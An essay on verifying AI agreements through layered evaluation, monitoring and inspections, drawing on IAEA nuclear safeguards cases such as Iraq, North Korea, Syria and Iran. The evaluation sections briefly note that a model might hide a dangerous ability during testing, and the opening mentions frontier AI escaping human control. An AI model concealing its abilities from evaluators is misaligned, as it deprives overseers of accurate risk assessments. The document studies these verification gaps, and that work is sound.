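# Pre-deployment evaluation, runtime monitoring and challenge inspections as layers of AI verification

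## What has to be verified, and what each layer can show

AI verification means checking whether a company or state follows the AI rules it has accepted. Such rules might cap the compute (computing power, mostly in specialised chips) used to train a model, require tests for dangerous abilities before release, or oblige a developer to maintain certain safeguards afterwards. Most of the interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because these could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or could escape human control. A government that takes those dangers seriously may still refuse to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether rival governments are restraining theirs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that agreements between states may depend on verification for this reason.

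One design for a verification regime has three layers. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer releases it or uses it internally. Runtime monitoring means observing the model's inputs, outputs and actions, or the chips it runs on, while it is in use. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a place or activity that someone suspects of breaking the rules. The idea of combining tools comes from arms control, where a United Nations panel of government experts found that combining them helps to offset the limits of each one (*Verification in All Its Aspects*, 2007).

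### Checking, measuring, watching, auditing

A developer might make four claims about a new model, M. The company tested M before release. M stayed below an agreed danger threshold, such as a certain level of skill at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company released M with stated protective measures, such as filters that block some requests. And M is the company's only model of that strength.

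Verifying this declaration is different from measuring M. In arms control, the standard definition of verification is gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. This definition appears in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the London research centre VERTIC. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about companies rather than treaties, uses the word more narrowly to mean confirming that a specific claim is true. Under both definitions, the checker needs evidence that the checked party does not fully control.

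An evaluation produces a measurement, for example that M solved 31 per cent of a set of hard laboratory problems. If the company ran the test on its own computers and chose which results to publish, outsiders have no verification of that measurement.

The handbook uses "monitoring" to mean the means of getting information for verification. A camera in a data centre monitors the room, but somebody still has to decide whether the footage shows a violation. Auditing is broader than any of these. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which can cover both whether the claims are true and whether the organisation's practice meets a standard. An auditor could therefore conclude that every statement about M is accurate but the company's safety work is poor.

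### From rule to consequence

A regime needs a rule, a declaration, a verifier, evidence, a finding and a consequence, and it can fail at any of them, including the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule such as "the model scores below Y on this benchmark" may be perfectly checkable and still fail in its purpose of preventing harm. If the threshold for M is set in the wrong place, flawless verification will confirm that a dangerous model complies with the rule.

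The declaration is what the inspected party reports about its own models, tests and computing facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) relies heavily on declarations. Under its proposal, organisations that might do forbidden research would declare themselves to the authorities, let an AI system screen their code, and in some cases host full-time auditors. Self-declaration gives the verifier a starting point, but an organisation that intends to break the rules has a strong incentive not to declare itself, so the regime also needs a way to find undeclared organisations.

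The verifier may be a government office, an independent body, an international agency or a rival state. It collects evidence and reaches a finding, which will often be ambiguous. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate one facility or team closely, demand more intrusive access than it normally has, or in an emergency require the inspected party to switch off computing clusters during the inquiry. The enforcing parties can also impose partial penalties, so that nobody gains from repeated ambiguous violations.

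Once a violation is found, someone has to respond to it. The United Nations panel held that verification deters only if the consequences of a violation are clear and assured. It separated inadvertent violations, which call for advice and help, from deliberate ones, which may call for action by the Security Council. The body that finds a violation is often not the one that decides the consequences, and much of the technical literature covers only detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, leaves the response open. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a regime with the same limit would give developers little reason to comply if they expected detection but no penalty.

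### What a check can get wrong

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require. The distinction comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies it to states' reports on nuclear material. Suppose the company also has a stronger model, N, and leaves it out. The declaration is then incomplete, even if everything it reports about M's test scores and filters is correct. The fourth statement, that M is the only model of its strength, is in effect a claim that the declaration is complete.

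Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. To check correctness, the verifier can examine a specific object, such as the model, the test log or the filter. Completeness is a claim about everything else the company owns and does. A single hidden model would disprove it, while searches that find nothing can never fully prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

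The verifier can also miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a party that has kept the rules. A check's detection probability is the chance that it reveals a violation if there is one. No check reaches 100 per cent, and UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that none needs to. Their test for arms control is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act.

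Reducing the chance of missing a cheat tends to increase the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest company, and vice versa. Baker and colleagues discuss a case in which the verifier meters the electricity that AI chips draw, estimates how much computation they performed, and compares this with what the company declared. The estimate depends on how efficiently the verifier assumes the chips ran. If it assumes near-perfect efficiency, a cheat cannot hide extra computation, but an honest company with less efficient chips will appear to have done more than it declared. Assuming a lower efficiency avoids wrongly suspecting the honest company but lets a cheat hide some computation. As a compromise, they suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping companies reach it.

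False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If 2 of 100 declarations are false, a check that catches 90 per cent of false declarations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones will flag, on average, 1.8 false declarations and 4.9 true ones. Nearly three in four alarms will therefore concern an innocent party. The check is still useful because it narrows 100 cases to about 7, but an alarm alone cannot establish that a declaration is false, so a regime needs to investigate before it imposes a penalty.

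### Who is checking whom

"Verification" covers three relationships that are easy to run together, and a method that serves well in one may be worth little in another.

When a company wants to assure the public, the usual worries are honest error, carelessness and selective reporting of flattering results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and the lower two suit this case. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, mostly with black-box access, which shows them only its inputs and outputs. They largely trust the company's statements and would not discover an undisclosed model. At the second level, they spend months, read internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. This can expose sloppy practice or cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

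A company may instead have to answer to a government, which can demand documents and impose penalties, and the company then has a stronger motive to conceal. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes legal sufficiency from verification feasibility. A developer may satisfy a statute by attesting to its own conduct even though no independent party could confirm what it attests. The work is a position paper from an AI company's laboratory and advocates particular technical methods, but the distinction holds regardless of the merits of those methods. A regulator that expects some concealment needs something closer to the third level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with years of continuous oversight and white-box access, including access to the model's internal workings.

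When states check each other, the government that could have compelled the company to cooperate may itself be hiding the violation. It can order a developer to lie, tamper with hardware, or watch and silence employees who might talk. To address this last problem, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also design their mechanisms against well-resourced states that are trying to cheat. They call for separate work on domestic regulation, where the adversaries are less capable. Brundage and colleagues describe their fourth level, which aims to withstand active deception by highly resourced opponents, as "treaty-grade". In January 2026, they judged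 it not yet feasible.

The levels do not correspond exactly to the relationships (Brundage and colleagues think the fourth level could one day be necessary at home as well). Still, the verifier must plan for more lying with each step from the first relationship to the third, and in the third, access is also harder to obtain. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that states that distrust each other want the strictest checks but are also the most anxious about letting inspectors in. Two governments also cannot just combine their domestic systems, because each would still have to confirm that the other's enforcement is genuine. *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves out how the United States and China would do this.

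### How the declaration about M could be false

Each of the four statements can fail in several ways, some of them innocent.

| Statement | How it could be false | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested M | It skipped tests or reported only the favourable ones | Evaluation, if outsiders run or repeat the tests |
| | It tested one version and released another | Monitoring that ties the running model to the tested one |
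| M stayed below the threshold | The testers failed to draw out M's full ability, or M hid it | Evaluation with deeper access; perhaps monitoring, if the ability shows in use |
| | The company later gave M new training or new tools | Monitoring for changes, followed by a new evaluation |
| M has the stated protective measures | The company never switched them on, or weakened them later | Monitoring |
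| | The public product has them, but a version for staff or one large customer does not | Monitoring, if it covers that version; otherwise an inspection |
| M is the only model of its strength | A stronger model runs in a declared data centre under a false description | Monitoring of the chips; an inspection |
| | A stronger model runs somewhere the company never declared | An inspection, if someone knows where to look |

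Several of these failures can occur even when the test report is accurate. One is what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Another is "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same while the filters, tools or instructions around it change. Drift can happen without bad faith, for example when an engineer loosens a filter to stop it blocking harmless questions and doesn't realise that the declaration is now false. Scher and Thiergart list ensuring that the verifier evaluates the correct model among the main difficulties. They propose showing that the code and the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour) are the same in the test as in use.

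The threshold statement has a different weakness, which is that a test can more easily show that M has a dangerous ability than that M lacks it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that conceals an ability during a test leaves the same record as one that never had it. More tests of the same kind do not remove this problem, though better tests may make successful concealment less likely.

The last row depends entirely on inspection, which requires a lead. The United Nations panel thought challenge inspections could be useful for reaching undeclared sites, but said they require states willing to use them, a location identified in time, inspectors who arrive before the evidence is gone, and enough access to the site.

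### Declared and undeclared uses of compute

Baker and colleagues offer a more systematic way to see where tests and monitoring run out. They start from compute because large collections of AI chips are specialised and bulky, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no space. If every large-scale use of AI chips is accounted for, and every accounted-for use follows the rules, then no large-scale violation remains. Establishing this takes four tasks:

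- **1.A:** confirm that the declared uses of compute took place as declared, for instance that the company really produced M by the training run it describes.
- **1.B:** confirm that those declared uses have the properties the rules require, for instance that M scores below the threshold.
- **2.A:** confirm that declared computing clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
- **2.B:** confirm that there are no undeclared large-scale clusters.

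The first three statements about M belong to the declared side. Pre-deployment evaluation is a method for 1.B. Monitoring M in use helps with 1.A and 1.B, since it can show that the running model is the declared one and that its filters work. The fourth belongs to the undeclared side, where evaluating and monitoring M does not help, however well the verifier does it. Baker and colleagues note that one could have a perfect set of evaluations and still be unaware of hidden models that ought to undergo them. Checking a company's public products also cannot reveal a model that the company or a government uses only in private. Monitoring can help with 2.A if it covers all the chips in the declared data centres, not just those that serve M. For 2.B, the verifier has to look outside the declaration.

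This matters because a deliberate violator chooses where to cheat. If the detection probabilities for the four tasks are *p*(1.A), *p*(1.B), *p*(2.A) and *p*(2.B), a developer that wants to avoid detection will go where the probability is lowest, and for the regime as a whole

*P*(detection) ≈ min{*p*(1.A), *p*(1.B), *p*(2.A), *p*(2.B)}.

If the four values were, for illustration, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, the regime would catch a calculating violator about one time in ten. Better testing might raise the second value from 0.90 to 0.99, but the overall detection rate would stay at 0.10.

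The formula is a rule of thumb, and Baker and colleagues attach conditions to it. A violator might spread small violations over several tasks. It might also avoid the weakest point because exploiting it is too difficult. Building a secret data centre is a huge undertaking, while quietly weakening M's filters is easy, so a company might choose the filters despite the greater risk of detection. The formula also assumes that the violator acts strategically. A careless developer does not pick the weakest link, so the quality of evaluation and monitoring directly affects whether a skipped test or a drifting filter is caught. The case for checking for undeclared activity is therefore strongest between rival states and weakest where a basically honest company is trying to reassure its customers.

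Even all four tasks together would miss smaller-scale uses of AI, because "large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Training a second model as strong as M from scratch would probably cross that threshold, but copying M, removing its protective measures with a little extra training and running it for a handful of users would not. Baker and colleagues accept that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use.

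## How IAEA safeguards combine routine checks and special inspections

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material and facilities, known as safeguards, began mainly as a way to confirm what states declared. In 1991, inspectors in Iraq found a large secret nuclear programme that these checks had missed. The agency has since added ways to look for undeclared activity.

Most of the system operates under comprehensive safeguards agreements. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to conclude these agreements with the IAEA. *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that they last indefinitely and follow a model text called INFCIRC/153. Under this text, the IAEA has both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all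 the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including material the state has not declared.

In each such state the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. A state could, for example, take fuel from a declared store, slip extra uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, or build a secret plant.

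### What a state declares

The state must send the IAEA an initial report listing all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which a new agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to build a national inventory, which it updates from later reports. The state reports shipments, receipts and other changes within 30 days of the end of each month, and sends a full list whenever an operator counts its physical stock.

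The state also fills in a questionnaire for each facility, describing its layout, the form and flow of the nuclear material, and the operator's accounting methods. The IAEA uses the answers to divide the plant into accounting areas and choose where to measure. Inspectors then visit to check that the building matches the description. Without this check, an undeclared pipe could carry material around a measuring point without it appearing in the accounts.

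Inspectors want to see a facility's design early enough to plan their safeguards for it. The original rule required states to submit the design about 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material. The current rule requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the rule. Iran has since announced plans for new reactors without giving the agency early designs.

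### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its checks around detecting the loss of a significant quantity of material, rather than every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. Its timeliness goals set how quickly it aims to detect an abrupt diversion.

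| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
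| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel has been inside a reactor and is intensely radioactive, so a state would have to chemically separate the useful material before using it in a weapon. Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment. Because these steps take time, the IAEA can check both materials less often.

*Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's planning rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goals for plutonium metal do not meet that rule, since a state could in principle finish the weapon components weeks before a monthly check. But the IAEA makes its conversion estimates deliberately pessimistic by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and by leaving out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.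 A state without those preparations would take longer, but inspectors may not know which states have made them.

### Balancing the books

Material accounting works like stocktaking in a shop. The operator starts with the stock at the last count, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

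MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Inspectors at a power reactor can count whole fuel assemblies, so even one missing assembly is a serious discrepancy. Material is harder to account for at plants that handle powders and liquids. Instruments are imprecise and some material sticks inside pipes and filters, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference.

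The IAEA acknowledges that accounting is unlikely to reveal a diversion hidden in material unaccounted for (MUF) if the plant is very large or measures its material poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of that, or 8 kg. To raise a false alarm no more than one year in twenty at a plant that has diverted nothing, the IAEA should react only when MUF exceeds about 13 kg. An operator who removed one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium) over the year would then exceed that threshold only about 26 per cent of the time.

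Someone diverting material from such a plant can therefore keep accurate records and rely on measurement error to hide the loss. They can also falsify the records so that the missing material still appears to be there. In that case the records balance, and an inspector can discover the fraud only by measuring the containers.

### How many containers to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they take a random sample. The size of the sample depends on how many containers a cheat would have to falsify. If a store holds *N* similar containers and *d* of them are false, a sample of *n* leaves any given false container unexamined with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance of missing all *d* is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β, the highest acceptable chance of missing the fraud, gives the IAEA's basic sampling rule:

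*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

Take a store with 1,000 cans of plutonium, each holding 0.8 kg. To steal one significant quantity, a cheat has to empty 10 cans. If the IAEA accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing this, then

*n* ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 1,000 × 0.2057 ≈ 206.

Inspectors can thus measure about a fifth of the cans and have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If each can held 8 kg, a cheater would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 900 cans for the same chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore more effective when a meaningful violation has to involve many items.

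A cheater might remove a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. In that case *d* is 100 and the rule requires inspectors to sample only 23 cans, but their instruments must be able to detect that a can is 10 per cent short. A quick radiation reading that easily identifies an empty can may miss such a small shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides a sample among several measuring methods, ranging from quick and crude to slow and precise.

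The rule holds only under three assumptions. The operator must not be able to predict which cans the inspectors will choose. Nobody may fill the gaps with material borrowed from another plant, which the IAEA lists as a known method of concealment. *N* must also be the true number of cans, because a random sample from the state's list can reveal false entries but not cans the state never listed.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

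Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep their measurements valid after they leave. An inspector measures the contents of a store, closes it and seals the door. If the seal is intact at the next visit and there is no other way in, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras serve the same purpose in places where people have to keep working, such as the pool where a reactor operator stores used fuel. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that an item they checked has not changed or been replaced.

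A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not physically prevent theft. It must therefore be hard to copy. For one common type of metal seal, the agency records unique marks inside the seal before use and compares them after an inspector removes it. Cameras need similar protection against someone replacing new pictures with old ones.

A seal may break or a camera may fail for innocent reasons. The state must still send a special report when the arrangements change unexpectedly, and inspectors may have to measure the material again. A new measurement can restore confidence if all the material is still there. If some is missing, the measurement shows how much, but not when it left or where it went.

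### Routine access and its limits

Inspectors' right of access depends on the purpose of the visit. They use ad hoc inspections to check a country's initial report before routine arrangements are in place, and can also use them to check material before it leaves the country or after it arrives. When checking the initial report, inspectors may go wherever the report or a related inspection indicates there is nuclear material. In later routine inspections, they have access only to agreed "strategic points" in each facility and to the accounting records.

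The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice. The agreements also limit the total inspection effort, which for a reactor is at most 50 person-days a year. A state can refuse a particular inspector.

At some plants, the IAEA uses what it calls mailbox declarations to compensate for limited inspection time. A fuel factory might send daily figures for receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the latest figures with the material in the factory. The operator must submit the figures before knowing which days the inspectors will check, so one unexpected visit is also a check on the entries for days when nobody comes.

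The IAEA's routine operation is large. In October 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

### Iraq and the problem of the complete list

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found none missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave much wider powers to inspectors, who then uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings routine inspections did not cover.

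The routine checks were designed to show that declared material was still where it should be, and on the whole they did. Better seals or larger samples would not have helped the IAEA find undeclared material. Iraq's agreement already covered such material on paper, but the agency had few practical means of searching for it and rarely tried.

The IAEA already had one power that went beyond routine inspections, the special inspection. Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to make one to verify a special report, such as a report of lost material. It also allows one if the agency considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to fulfil its responsibilities. An inspection counts as special if it exceeds the normal inspection effort or reaches places or information outside the normal access.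 In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, reaffirmed that the agency could use this power.

Under paragraph 77, the state and the IAEA must consult immediately, and the agency gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the refusal continues, the Board can also report the case to the Security Council. The IAEA can demand a special inspection, but it cannot carry one out while the state refuses access.

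### Romania and North Korea

In 1992, the IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania at the invitation of the government that had succeeded the communist regime, which fell in 1989. The new government wanted the old regime's nuclear activities examined, and inspectors confirmed that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA Board informed the Security Council, which had no need to act. Because the government cooperated, the case provides little evidence of how special inspections work when a state resists.

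North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1992. In its initial report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations over several years, and therefore probably had more than it had declared.

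American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste. Waste from these sites could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance in April and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

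It was impressive that IAEA inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months, using physical evidence that the country had apparently not expected them to be able to interpret. But they needed North Korea's consent to find out how inaccurate the declaration was.

### The Additional Protocol

Special inspections were too confrontational to be the IAEA's usual way of looking for undeclared activity. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a review meant to improve its ability to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could adopt some of the resulting measures under its existing authority, but others needed new consent from states. For these, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 for states to adopt alongside their safeguards agreements.

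Under the protocol, a state declares its uranium mines, research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. The IAEA can compare these declarations with one another. A state that reports no enrichment work but makes parts for enrichment centrifuges, for example, would need to explain the discrepancy.

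The protocol also introduced complementary access, which lets inspectors visit locations outside the routine inspection system. They may visit places on a declared nuclear site to check that there is no undeclared material, or other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has reported. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. When inspectors are already on a site for another visit, it can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Complementary access addresses the weakness at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been close to the secret work but had no right to enter the next building.

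Once inside, inspectors can look around, examine records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces with cotton cloth. Laboratories search these swipes for particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal whether someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby. The method is so sensitive that the sampling team sometimes swipes its own hands and clothing first, to check that it didn't bring the particles in.

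Complementary access has limits. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. The IAEA may not check a state's expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically", and must give its reasons for a visit in writing. The state can ask for managed access, which protects commercial or sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If the state cannot provide access to a place, it must try to satisfy the agency in some other way.

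### Why there was no special inspection in Syria

Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour. The United States later said the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military facility and refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other sites that might be connected to it.

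The conditions for a special inspection in Syria seemed to be met, yet the IAEA never formally requested one. Several factors probably weighed against it. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site before inspectors first arrived, so a second visit was likely to yield less evidence. Syria was also likely to refuse, and the Board was divided over how to respond. A refusal without consequences might have made the power to request special inspections look weaker than leaving it unused, although other states could also judge from its disuse how likely the agency was to invoke it.

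In 2011 the IAEA concluded from the evidence it had that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. The Security Council took no action. Access to the suspected sites improved only after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and its successor agreed to cooperate with the agency.

### Comparing three streams of information

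Since the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA has placed less weight on examining facilities one by one and more on checking whether everything it knows about a state is consistent. It uses three sources of information. The state provides declarations, reports and answers to questions. The agency's own work produces inspection results, environmental samples and material balances. Outside sources include scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and information from other governments. The great majority of the information comes from the state and the agency's own work.

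Analysts compare the information streams and follow up on inconsistencies. In North Korea, samples contradicted the state's declaration, and satellite images suggested where inspectors might find an explanation. No single stream would have been enough, because the declaration was false, the samples could not show how much plutonium existed, and the images could not show what was inside the buildings.

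To decide where to look, analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for one weapon. A state might, for example, divert used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly separate its plutonium at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. Detecting any of these steps can expose the whole plan. Analysts assess what the state is technically able to do without judging its intentions.

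Information from other governments can point to places a state has left out of its declaration, but those governments have their own interests. The IAEA reviews and validates what it receives. States under inspection may still suspect that the agency is working for their enemies. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the United States offered $20 million in November 2026 for information on Iran's nuclear work, and that Iran complained the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi told Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

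### The yearly conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state where it can. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw it only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only if it has found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The conclusion is a judgement based on a thorough search, and the IAEA says plainly that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

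In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of them had additional protocols. For 75 of those 137, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others with protocols, it confirmed this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without protocols, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So even in a mature system with wide legal powers, the IAEA gave assurance about undeclared activity for fewer than half the states with comprehensive agreements.

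The IAEA draws no conclusion for some states, including those that keep an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement that reduces checks in countries with little nuclear material. It has decided that it can no longer draw conclusions for these states because its ability to verify anything there is so limited.

A good record can also reduce later scrutiny, because the IAEA can check certain facilities less intensively once it has drawn the broader conclusion. This frees inspectors for other work, but a mistaken conclusion could make a later violation easier.

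### Iran: detecting a problem and resolving it

Iran is now involved in two disputes over safeguards. The older one began when inspectors found uranium traces at several places Iran had not declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful. The newer dispute is about inspectors' access to declared sites and material since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

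In the older case, the IAEA detected the problem and then spent years asking for a credible explanation of the traces, which it has still not received. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA's rules oblige the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the states behind the eventual referral say in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board repeatedly put this off to give Iran time to cooperate. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

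The newer dispute is about continuity of knowledge. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation in July. An agreement in September 2025 on how to resume inspections lasted only until November, when Iran declared it void.

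Satellite images have since filled a small part of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and asked to inspect it. Iran refused. Analysts cannot tell from the images whether the vehicles are carrying uranium. In September, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, said the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. No inspector has confirmed that estimate.

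On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal, but Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The Iranian news site Tabnak recounts this in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), its version of Grossi's report of 13 November.

In that report, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Tabnak points out that this does not prove diversion. The agency is saying that it does not know, not that it counted the material and found some missing. The distinction is fair, but the agency usually aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by then it had been without access to the stock for about 17 months.

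Iran still allows inspections at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where they took place in September and October 2026, but it argues that it cannot give inspectors normal access while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran's fear that inspections and military action are linked is understandable, because the first Israeli strikes came one day after the non-compliance finding. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. A special inspection would not avoid this disagreement, because Iran is already refusing the routine access it owes.

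On 18 November 2026 Grossi repeated that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, and called for gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said days earlier that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. If they return, they will have to find and measure the uranium again. If some is missing, the bombs may have buried or scattered it, or someone may have moved it, and the months without surveillance will make it harder to tell which.

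## What an evaluation before release establishes

Evaluators give an AI model tasks and infer its abilities from the results, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is in the way that a scale measures plutonium for IAEA inspectors. A company's statement that its model stayed below the danger threshold usually rests on such tests. The tests can prove the statement false, but they can support it only with several extra assumptions, some of which recent models have made harder to defend.

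### From threat to threshold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends that evaluators start from a specific path to harm, such as a criminal using a model's coding skill to attack critical infrastructure. That path determines whom the evaluators should imitate. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble an inexperienced person's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such people.

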